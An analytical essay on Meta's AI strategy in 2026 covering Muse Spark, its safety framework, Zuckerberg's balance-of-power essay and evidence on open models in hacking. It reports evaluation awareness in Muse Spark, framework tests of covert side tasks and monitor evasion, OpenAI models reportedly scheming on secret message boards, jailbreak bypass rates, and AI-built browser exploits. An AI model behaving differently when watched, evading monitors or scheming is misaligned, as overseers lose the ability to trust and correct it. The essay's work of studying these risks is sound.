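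Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a version of Muse Spark shortly before the launch. It found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. Muse Spark called some scenarios "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. A model that does this may behave worse when it thinks it is not being tested. Meta investigated and found early signs that the awareness changed the model's behaviour on a small subset of the tests, none of them about dangerous abilities. It decided that this was no reason to delay the launch.

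Meta may well have been right. But in 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that many outsiders should be able to examine a model so that safety would not depend on its maker's judgement, and that argument applied well here. Without the weights, outsiders could query the model only in the ways Meta allowed. A researcher who had them could look for the internal activity that occurs when the model identifies a prompt as a likely test, suppress that activity, and check whether the model still answers honestly.

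### A new safety framework

In April 2026, Meta published the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* with Muse Spark, replacing its safety framework from February 2025. The new framework changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, and "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" for critical-risk ones. Meta may now release a model in either tier once it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

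Meta had always been free to release a high-tier model after reducing the risk, but the new wording makes release the expected outcome. The change to the critical tier is larger, because Meta can now continue working on the model while it builds the safeguards.

On the other hand, the framework covers more dangers. Meta's main test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, meaning that it would be a material factor. The earlier test was whether it would "uniquely enable" one. Meta also added loss of control to the dangers it covers.

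Meta first tests a version of the model without safeguards. In cybersecurity, it starts with simple exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds less than 75 per cent of the time in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and stops there. This is a sensitive test because, if the attempts are independent, a model that solves an exercise on 13 per cent of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten tries about 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75).

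Meta provisionally rates a model high-risk if it reaches the threshold, and will not deploy it until it has gone through harder tests. Meta confirms the rating if, for instance, the model gets through a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alert, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

To assess loss-of-control risk, Meta first tests whether a model can reliably finish programming tasks that take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can secretly pursue a second task while doing the one it was given. If the model can do such things, Meta then tests whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, and whether it can detect the system that monitors it and evade it unnoticed. Meta also measures how inclined a model is to deceive, since the ability to deceive matters less in a model that seldom uses it.

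Meta assesses chemical and biological weapons risks through automated tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and studies with human participants. If a model is above the moderate tier, its safeguards must then pass testing. In Meta's example, a model passes on one set of biological questions if it answers safely at least 80 per cent of the time in ordinary use and at least 40 per cent of the time when the tester applies a typical set of tricks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to more than half the questions from people who knew the tricks. Meta called the figures illustrative and said it might raise them for more capable models.

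The framework also partly fixes its predecessor's baseline, which rose with every company's release. Meta now counts an outcome as catastrophic only if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI", so new models no longer raise the baseline. But Meta's studies with human participants, which most directly measure how much a model helps an attacker, still include existing AI models in their baseline, so that baseline still rises as new models come out.

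### What Meta requires before it publishes weights

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) applies the same thresholds to open and closed models but assumes different attackers. Someone attacking a closed model can send it questions and try to trick it, while someone attacking an open model can train it further. If Meta might publish a model's weights, it therefore commits to fine-tuning the model on the dangerous subject itself to find out how capable an attacker could make it. It will do the same for a closed model if customers can fine-tune it. Mowshowitz had asked for almost exactly this in 2024.

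A model can be safe enough to offer as a closed service but too risky to release for download, and Muse Spark may have been such a model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* rated its chemical and biological abilities as likely to be "high risk" before safeguards. Meta filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse, and added further checks on its own servers. It concluded that these measures were enough and released Muse Spark inside its assistant. A downloaded model does not come with the server checks, and users can train away the refusals. To release Muse Spark for download, Meta would have had to show that the model stayed at moderate risk even after an expert had retrained it to raise that risk.

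Meta did not give this as its reason for keeping the weights private, though it would have been a respectable one and fits what Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 better than anything else in the record. Meta reported no test of an open version and did not say that Muse Spark had failed one. By October it was assessing models under a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and it gave its new open model extra safety training because anyone would be able to download it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

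Under the framework, if a model is very good at finding software flaws, Meta will also study whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, and will consider giving access to defenders such as large software companies, security firms and widely used open-source projects. Giving defenders the better model is a surer way to keep them ahead than giving everyone similar models, which Zuckerberg proposed in 2024, but it works only while the weights are private.

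Either Wang, the chief AI officer, or the director of alignment and risk, who reports to him, decides whether to release a model. Wang therefore led the unit that built the models and could also approve them, which is a poor arrangement because the decision could delay his own launches. In August 2026 Meta said it would give its independent directors authority over the safety criteria, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Outsiders did get more information than before, because Meta promised a public report on the risks of every frontier release, open or closed, and a revised report if it later published the weights of a closed model.

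### Meta starts selling access

On 9 July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* reported large improvements in programming and in the use of tools and computers. The model was closed, but developers could now pay to use it through the Meta Model API, which let their apps send questions to Meta's servers and get answers back. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* assessed the model under the April framework with this wider access in mind.

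Quartz (2026) reported that Meta had never before charged businesses for access to one of its models. Meta charged $1.25 per million tokens a customer sends and $4.25 per million the model writes. Zuckerberg said this was roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models.

The model Meta sold was good but not the best. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that it led two rankings of tool use and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Fortune (2026) reported that it trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one programming leaderboard.

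Zuckerberg argued in his 2024 letter that releasing a model cost Meta no revenue because Meta did not sell access to its models. That stopped being true with the new service. If Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.1, any cloud company could download them and sell access to the same model for little more than the cost of its chips, and Meta would have to match the price or lose customers. Meta could forbid this in the licence, but that would make the model less open.

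Selling access to its best model gave Meta a reason to withhold the weights that it had not had in 2024. The reason was still weak, because Meta made most of its money from advertising and, at a quarter of its rivals' prices, would not earn much per customer. Publishing the weights would have lost it little revenue, but the loss would grow with each new customer. Zuckerberg had described this case, in which the model becomes the product, to Patel in April 2024.

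The service also shows how far Meta had moved from 2024, when Zuckerberg hoped Llama would become the standard that the rest of the industry built its tools around. The Meta Model API instead works with software that developers already use for OpenAI's models (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*). This was sensible for a newcomer, since OpenAI's customers could try Muse Spark without rewriting much code. It also made leaving Meta just as easy, which gives less reason for Zuckerberg's earlier fear that the owner of a closed model could trap everyone who depended on it.

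Only developers in the United States could sign up at first. In March 2024, Meta had warned the US government that restricting American model releases would leave developers around the world relying on other countries' models. The government never imposed such restrictions, but Meta released no new downloadable flagship model from April 2025 until October 2026. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the best American open models became "largely irrelevant" over that period to customers who needed top performance. Those customers turned to Chinese open models.

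## August 2026: Zuckerberg's argument from the balance of power

Zuckerberg argued for openness again in the summer of 2026, while Meta's best model was still closed. He previewed his case in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026). He wrote that the question was no longer whether superintelligence would exist "but who will have access to it" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). In a New York Times interview that week, he called it "literally impossible" to build one benevolent superintelligence aligned with everyone at once (reported in Knapp, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, 2026).

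The full version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, appeared on 10 August and was about 6,500 words long. In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued for open models and presented safety as one of their benefits. Now he argued for a balance of power and applied the idea to courts, companies, governments and runaway AI, with open models as a secondary part of the argument.

### Why Zuckerberg rejects a single superintelligence

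Zuckerberg was answering people who hope that researchers, given enough time, can align one superintelligence so well that it will look after everybody. He thought more research could not achieve this because people accept different trade-offs on important questions. Any single system would have to put some people's values above others', he argued, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.

He then turned to democracy and markets, where "people and institutions with competing interests naturally check and balance each other". He argued that if a few people, companies or governments hold superintelligence, or if AI itself does, everyone else will do worse. He concluded that the safest course is to give it to as many people as possible, in a way that favours individuals over institutions. He told Axios (2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks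 others discussed.

Zuckerberg's premise about values is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he thought. No system can give everyone what they want, but being good to everyone requires less than that. A judge cannot please both sides of a lawsuit but can still treat both fairly. People who disagree about religion and taxes mostly agree that they do not want to die in an epidemic. Later in the essay, Zuckerberg gave a better reason to distrust a single superintelligence, which is that no other system could check it if it went wrong. That reason holds even if everyone has the same values.

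The claim about competing interests is true under certain conditions. Companies check one another in a market because courts enforce contracts, and political parties do so because the loser of an election can usually compete in the next one. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic, illustrates the problem with the television drama *House of the Dragon*. One dynasty owns nearly all the dragons and enforces a brutal peace, until it splits into two sides that both have dragons and fight a ruinous civil war. A drama is not evidence, but Zuckerberg needed to explain why a balance between superintelligent rivals would be peaceful, and he mostly assumed it would be.

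He also presented the choice as one between concentrating power and distributing it, and wrote that some people think AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" is safe. Many of the people worried about AI instead wanted the US government to develop a way to slow the technology down and oversee it. According to Platformer, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, had signed a statement in July calling for this.

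### Superintelligent lawyers and hackers

Zuckerberg supported the argument with thought experiments. In one, a single person has a superintelligent lawyer and could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had such a lawyer, he wrote, courts would reach fairer results than they do today, when one side can often afford much better representation than the other.

The example is persuasive because a court already has what a balance of power needs. Each side can reply to the other, a judge decides, and a higher court can correct the judge. But the two lawyers might not be equal, because Meta intends to offer free versions of its agents and auction extra computing power. The richer side could pay for its AI lawyer to run for longer. Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, objected that auctions allocate by purchasing power rather than need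 (Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*). Still, many people now go to court without a lawyer, and a very good free one would be a large improvement for them even if the other side had a better one.

The cybersecurity example works differently because safety comes from removing flaws, and the two sides don't have to be equal. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system. If everyone has one, Zuckerberg argued, people will use them to find and repair the flaws, and every system will become more secure than it is now. It still matters who finds a flaw first. Zuckerberg acknowledged this by treating the near term separately, and said his conclusion would be "definitively true" only once superintelligence had made most of the world's code verifiably secure.

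In July 2024, Zuckerberg had relied on large institutions having more computing power than attackers who used similar models. In 2026 he added that defenders would "in some cases" have more advanced models too. That makes the defence more credible, but it requires somebody to withhold those models from everyone else, at least for a while.

Zuckerberg gave no thought experiment for biology, and one would be hard to construct, because giving everyone a superintelligent biologist would not let them update their immune systems overnight. He said this risk called for "additional humility". People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, which he suggested may be because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He proposed tighter control of dangerous materials, which he argued are easier to regulate than knowledge, and faster approval of new treatments. If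 harmful examples began to appear, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy".

Platformer objected that Zuckerberg never explained how his framework would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Controls on materials partly answer this objection, since they work before anyone is hurt. Waiting for examples of harm does not, and it is a particularly poor plan for open weights because nobody can recall them after a bad incident.

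### Agents for everyone, weights for some

Zuckerberg recommended that everyone have a personal agent and that Meta release some open models. The argument from the balance of power, if it works, supports the first recommendation but does not establish that anyone should publish weights.

The agents Zuckerberg described would work around the clock on a person's health, finances, career and relationships. Meta would run them, and people would use them through its apps and glasses. In a private mode, even Meta could not see what a person told the agent. Zuckerberg compared this to WhatsApp's encryption, but it is harder to do because WhatsApp's servers only pass on encrypted messages, while a model has to work on readable text. Meta would have to run the model on the user's own device or on servers designed to keep Meta from reading the data.

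None of this requires downloadable weights. If access creates the balance, a closed model in a free app creates it too. Few people could run a leading model at home anyway, and in the courtroom example, it doesn't matter to the judge whether the two AI lawyers run on their clients' own machines or on a company's servers.

To get from access to open weights, Zuckerberg needed the further premise that people who depend on a company's servers do not really hold the power they use, and his critics supplied it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, agreed with the essay's goal but disputed its means. He distinguished a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system. If every agent runs on Meta's infrastructure and under its licences, Meta is distributing access but keeping the power. "This is home ownership in a company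 town," he wrote (quoted in Shimabukuro 2026). Brandtzaeg similarly warned of an "illusion of decentralization", since the companies that own the data centres will still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost.

Competition partly answers Goertzel's objection to the essay. A user who dislikes Meta's agent can move to another company's, and Zuckerberg wrote that the balance would be stronger if several labs offered models with different values. But an agent that has managed someone's money and health for years will be harder to leave than a search engine. Open weights are a better answer, because nobody can withdraw or alter a model that a person has already downloaded. The objection is therefore also the best argument for the open models promised in the essay.

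Zuckerberg's argument supports opening more than Meta offered, though. A person who leaves the company's service can only be as independent as the best downloadable model allows. If that model is a year behind the closed ones, so is the legal help it can give them in court. Zuckerberg wrote only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He said openness prevents centralisation and helps people secure their systems, but gave no rule for deciding which models to open or how far they might lag behind the closed ones. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model, the same day.

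Zuckerberg called it "the most dangerous scenario" for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however much they invoked safety. He was describing models that only their makers use, not closed models that labs sell access to. Meta had planned something closer to this scenario in January 2025, when he told investors that the company would at first keep its AI engineer for internal use.

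### The case for American leadership

The essay's section on China reads more like Meta's submissions to Washington than like the rest of the essay. Zuckerberg kept the 2024 conclusion that America must lead but changed much of the argument around it.

| Question | Meta's case in 2024 | Zuckerberg in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What America should lead | The one open standard that Clegg expected to emerge | AI as a whole, and the open models that will make up a large share of its use |
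| Delays to releases | Restrictions on American open models would hand the market to other countries | Even a month's delay to any American model could be a significant risk |
| Government access | Meta tests its own models before release | Labs share unfinished models with the government during training |
| Keeping AI from China | Closing American models will not work | Export controls on chips do work, and should continue |
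| Chinese open models | They may carry censorship or serve unfriendly governments | People should remain free to use them, and American ones should be better |
| Distillation | Llama 3.1's licence allowed it if the new model's name began with "Llama" | Policy should protect the right to learn from anything one can observe |

The forecast of a single standard had gone, which was an improvement, because several families of open models had shared the market since 2024.

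Zuckerberg had changed his view of how much a lead in AI is worth. In July 2024 he wrote that competition was so close that giving away any one model would give away little advantage. In August 2026 he again described very close competition, in which companies copy innovations within months, but concluded that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If so, a company that publishes its best model as soon as it is ready gives away a valuable advantage, to China among others. Meta could avoid the contradiction by opening models only once they are a few months behind its best. That fits the promise to open "some" models, but the argument then supports keeping Meta's best models closed.

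Zuckerberg was less absolute about delays than his most quoted sentence suggests. He allowed that if American labs were more than a few months ahead, taking longer to reduce new risks might be safer, and that the government might need to have an advanced system for a period before others did. In September he said that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety. He was therefore objecting to fixed waiting periods imposed by a government. Platformer complained that he treated any precaution that slowed American releases as a hazard. That fairly describes the essay's emphasis but leaves out his exception.

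Instead of a waiting period, Zuckerberg proposed that labs give the government checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and engineers to help use them. Officials could then look for flaws in critical systems and fix them before the finished model came out. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google already did. In August, then, Zuckerberg was offering earlier access than Meta had agreed to give.

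This early access would be useful for computer security, where a few weeks' notice allows a lot of patching. It is weaker as a safety test, because the last stages of training often add much of a model's skill at long tasks, and an early copy may not show what the finished one can do. Zuckerberg also did not give the government any power to stop a release. It is odd for an author so worried about tyranny to hand the strongest models to the state first. He argued that the public would lose nothing, since nobody would have to wait. Goertzel counted the privileged access of American defence and intelligence agencies among the exceptions to "everyone".

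The support for chip controls is easier to square with 2024. Spies can carry off a model on a thumb drive, as Zuckerberg had warned then, but nobody can copy a shipment of chips that way. Open weights do undercut the controls, as NTIA had pointed out, because a rival who downloads a model is spared the cost of training one. (The rival still needs chips to run the model for many users, so the controls would keep some of their force.)

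Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models because he thought it would leave Americans with worse AI and fewer suppliers. This position was more generous to foreign models than Meta's warnings of 2024. To help American labs catch up, he wanted protection for distillation and looser rules on training data, which he said bound American labs more tightly than foreign ones.

Zuckerberg's principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe would also let DeepSeek distill American models, which would make the two-month lead harder to keep. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distilled American models, and that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of doing so. Platformer pointed out that the principle would also let Meta train on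 the work of labs that were ahead of it, that chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and that looser data rules would help it in lawsuits over the works it had used for training. These points are all true, but a policy that benefits Meta can still be right. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), which is hostile to Meta, agreed with "basically everything" in this part of the essay.

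Zuckerberg wanted the leading systems to "encode our values", meaning American and democratic ones. Elsewhere in the essay, he said an agent should share its user's values, not its maker's. The two claims are consistent only if the value Meta exports is letting people choose for themselves. That is a coherent liberal position, but it implies that an American agent would also help a user who rejects democracy act on that view.

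### When one system can outgrow the rest

Zuckerberg himself raised the most serious difficulty for his argument, recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. He wrote that any lab that did not give its AI substantial computing power for this would "inherently fall behind". But a system that improved itself well might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined.

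Suppose a system has a share *s* of the world's computing power and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else. It matches all the others combined when *ks* = 1 − *s*, which gives *s* = 1/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 100, the share is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. A company would not need anything close to a monopoly on computing power to create the single superintelligence that the essay warns against.

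Zuckerberg considered whether several labs might reach this point together and their systems might check one another. He thought that might work if some of the systems were benevolent, but saw no way to count on it. He argued that "the significant majority of intelligence must be directed by people". Meta, other labs and cloud companies would have to build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement and still use most of their capacity for people's goals.

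The rest of the argument depends on this condition. Lawyers can check other lawyers, and defenders can check attackers, only while no party is stronger than all the others combined. Publishing weights or giving away agents does not guarantee that. If everyone has an equally good agent in January and one system is 100 times as efficient by June, the agents no longer balance each other's power. Whether this happens depends on what a few labs do with their own machines.

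The condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because Zuckerberg stated it in terms of intelligence but proposed to meet it by allocating computing power. In an invented example, the world has 100 units of computing power and one lab owns 10. The lab keeps its promise by giving 8 units to its users and 2 to a self-improving system. If the system becomes 100 times as efficient and only the system benefits, its 2 units do the work of 200, against 98 for everyone else. If the lab immediately passes the new methods on to its users, their 8 units do the work of 800 and people are ahead again.

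So a lab that keeps the promise can still fail to preserve the balance of power, and the speed at which improvements spread matters more than how the lab divides its chips. This could have been an argument for openness, since publishing an improved model is the fastest way to spread the gains. But publishing it would also give everyone a system able to improve itself, which Zuckerberg presumably did not want.

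It is also unclear who would keep the labs to such a promise. By Zuckerberg's own account, a lab that devotes too little computing power to self-improvement falls behind, so each lab has a reason to devote more whenever a rival does, which raises the amount needed "to remain competitive". He gave no percentage and no way for outsiders to check one. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Zuckerberg did not support it, and replied that every lab already had "the responsibility and incentive" to go at a safe pace, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported. In the same post, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that Meta had committed the significant majority of its computing power to serving people, and that other labs could do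 the same.

Zuckerberg trusted each lab to hold back by itself in September, which is hard to reconcile with the race he had described in August, one that punished any lab for holding back. He had also written that labs "should coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system showed any sign of harmful behaviour, so he was willing to coordinate only after a warning. Platformer thought the warnings had already come, when OpenAI models hacked other organisations and schemed against the company on secret message boards. Those models did not control their own improvement, but they had escaped the control of a leading lab, and it would be strange to wait for a more capable system to do the same before coordinating.

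Fortune (2026) reported that the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and wanted governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Zuckerberg would reply that a pause gives the lead to whoever ignores it. That is a real weakness, but his own plan shares it, because it also fails if one capable lab decides not to take part.

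### What Zuckerberg assumes about alignment

Zuckerberg complained that most labs use alignment to impose their own values. He gave the example of a leading model that would not help write a letter to a school's prospective parents, on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. Meta would define alignment as helping each person pursue their own goals, within "important legal and safety boundaries".

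He then argued that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they cannot trust, and will not trust agents that act against their interests. So if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, he concluded, the problem of aligning agents with individuals "will have" been solved, and this "should be sufficient" for a safe balance of power.

The inference assumes that people can tell when a product is working against them, and that they then stop using it. Meta's history casts doubt on both assumptions. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram. Brandtzaeg noted that a New Mexico jury had found that Meta deceived people about the safety of its platforms and enabled the sexual exploitation of young people, which led to a $375 million penalty. Days before the essay appeared, a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm.

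Billions of users will notice if an agent books the wrong flights, and there will be strong commercial pressure to fix it. They are much less likely to notice a fault that appears only in rare circumstances or that the agent conceals. Muse Spark, for example, had often recognised that Apollo Research was testing it, and many users can trust such a model without learning how it behaves when the stakes are higher. If most users rely on agents built on the same model, those agents share its faults and may fail together when they ought to be checking one another.

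An agent that serves its user perfectly can also harm other people. Roy Austin, who was Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, asked what happens when users value bullying or misinformation, or want a strategy for oppressing a whole community (Austin (2026), in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*). Zuckerberg could point to the legal and safety boundaries. These may hold in an agent on Meta's servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. He could also say that the victims will have their own agents, though these would help less against a mob than against a fraudulent letter.

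Even if widespread adoption proved that agents were aligned, it would not be evidence about a system that nobody adopts, such as an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg wrote that such an AI is "by definition" directing its own goals, and it is the system most able to upset the balance.

### Supporters of openness who distrust Meta

Some of the essay's sharpest critics agreed with its defence of open models. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital-rights group that has campaigned against Meta's business for years, wrote that Zuckerberg was right about open-source AI and the dangers of centralisation. It said people need capable open models to understand and resist the AI that others will use to manipulate and cheat them. But it suspected him of "the Google Android play", in which a company uses free licences to win the market and then adds parts that only it controls. The group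 wrote that "we will have lost" if everyone ends up with a Meta-designed system, even a fully open one.

In 2024 Clegg had held up Android as a model for American AI. Phone makers can use Android's basic code for free, but most also want Google's app store and services, and Google sets the terms for those. The same could happen if Meta followed an open model with its own agent, payment system and glasses. Developers would be protected if several companies published good open models, because they could then reject Meta's additions and switch to another model. Fight for the Future wanted this kind of competition, and by August 2026 Chinese companies were providing much of it.

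Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected to Zuckerberg being the one to make the argument. Masnick had long argued for decentralised technology, and regarded Zuckerberg as the person most responsible for replacing an open web with a closed one and for suing companies that tried to build on it. He thought Zuckerberg had started to worry about concentrated power just as Meta stopped holding the power that mattered. This does not make the argument wrong, and Masnick did not claim that it did, but it is a reason to expect Meta to support openness only while it is behind.

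The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a reply by Brendan Luyt, who teaches information studies in Singapore. He wrote that Zuckerberg's essay assumed, without examining either idea, that a company can simply supply access to "everyone" and that wide access is good in itself. In 2015 Zuckerberg had defended a scheme to subsidise Facebook access in developing countries, and Luyt judged that Facebook gained most from it. In Myanmar, UN investigators documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech.

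Facebook's record in Myanmar is better evidence against Meta's agents than against open weights. Facebook was a service that one company ran, and the company failed to moderate the content it amplified. An open model has no central feed, but it also has no central moderator, so a government or militia that misuses one does not have to fear that Meta will eventually intervene.

Austin doubted that access would be equal. He cited figures that 22 per cent of Americans lack broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access. He also asked what users would give up in exchange for a free agent, since advertisers could pay to have it steer them towards their products. Open weights would not help people without a connection, but they would let others offer an agent without advertising. Austin also objected that Meta was spending tens of millions of dollars against candidates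 who favoured AI regulation while its founder praised the power of ordinary people to check large companies. People exercise that power partly by voting, which a personal agent does not strengthen.

### The board's new role

Zuckerberg applied the principle to his own control over model releases. He wrote that it was not in his interest, Meta's or the world's for anyone to be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence reaches the public. Meta would therefore have its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and check each new model against them. He encouraged other labs to do the same.

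The change gives control of the criteria to people who are not trying to launch a product. That corrects the main fault of the April framework, which let Wang approve his own unit's models. Zuckerberg did not say whether the board could stop a release that failed its review.

The directors cannot be fully independent of Zuckerberg either. In October 2026 the Chan Zuckerberg holding companies had about 56.1 per cent of the votes in Meta, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), which is enough to choose the board. On 20 October they used those votes alone to approve a new class of non-voting shares by written consent. Meta can use the new shares to raise money and pay staff without diluting Zuckerberg's control. A committee of independent directors had examined the plan and unanimously recommended it.

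Such a board can still be useful. Worried employees can take objections to it, and Zuckerberg would find it embarrassing to overrule directors whose authority he had advertised. But the check lasts only as long as he wants it to, and the essay argued against relying on the goodwill of whoever holds the power.

On 29 September, after a lunch with President Trump, Zuckerberg announced that several AI companies had agreed to assess their own risks, accept outside audits and have their boards review the auditors' reports, according to B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026). He called it a beginning. Trump described the statement as "morally binding". Yank-Jacobs (2026) called the statement toothless in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* and reported that Zuckerberg had written it himself.

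## The evidence of 2025 and 2026 on whether open models help defenders or attackers

Zuckerberg's arguments in 2024 and 2026 both rest on the factual claim that society becomes more secure when capable models are widely available. In 2024 he could support it only by comparing models with open-source software. By 2026 open models were good enough at hacking that people could use them to attack and defend real systems, so there was some evidence to test the claim.

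The claim concerns damage, which is hard to count. Strong evidence for it would be a fall in successful attacks as open models improved, with signs that the fall was due to defenders who had no good closed model available. Growing damage from attackers who turned to open models because closed ones refused their requests or the developers banned them would be strong evidence against it. Test scores don't support either side, since a model that is good at finding flaws can help both attackers and defenders. An incident is also weak evidence about open weights if a closed model would have led to the same result.

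Zuckerberg expected his conclusion to hold fully only once AI had secured most of the world's code, so a year in which open models helped attackers more than defenders would not refute him. It would still matter to a company deciding whether to publish a model that year.

### How far open models lag in hacking

On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Its researchers Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put models' cybersecurity test results on a single scale, then looked up when closed models had reached the best open model's score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160. Its score was between those of two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).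 By October the leading closed models scored 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the estimate is rough.

Epoch counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August, four to five months after the closed models it resembles. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures the lag between release dates. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

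AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking cryptography. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusted the network result less because it had only a few such networks, and none had defenders who fought back. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

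Open models were also cheaper to run. A full run against the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one Claude run. That would help against 70 badly protected companies, but much less against a single network where the model always fails at the same step.

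The lag matters because defenders can use it. In April, Anthropic announced a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. The company gave it only to chosen defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A developer that publishes its weights can give defenders such a head start only by delaying publication, as Zhipu briefly did with GLM-5.3. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that in mid-August Zhipu was giving the model only to selected security partners. Within weeks, anyone could download the weights.

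People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and GLM-5.3's were weak to begin with. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time using simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, and acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

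### What an open model could do to Firefox

A model's test score does not show whether it can harm people who keep their software up to date. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tried GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive it and work out which flaw it repairs.

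The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user just visited a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost more than $100,000, much of it for building a realistic test environment. The researchers spent about as much again on Google's Chrome and did not break it.

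The result puts a number on how fast defenders have to be. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose that fixes become public evenly through the week and that each goes out in the next update. An attacker who needs two days then has time to exploit 5/7 of them, or 71 per cent, and one who needs 12 hours has time for 93 per cent. With daily updates, the two-day attacker would always be too late. (In practice some fixes wait longer than a week, and users do not install updates at once.)

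This complicates Zuckerberg's claim in the August essay that widely used open-source software is more secure because many people can find its flaws and users can easily upgrade. Cheap models find flaws faster, but they also help attackers use a published fix against people who haven't installed it yet. Ament and colleagues recommended that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, which would make open-source software slightly less open.

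The experiment also helped defenders. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October. The researchers made no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

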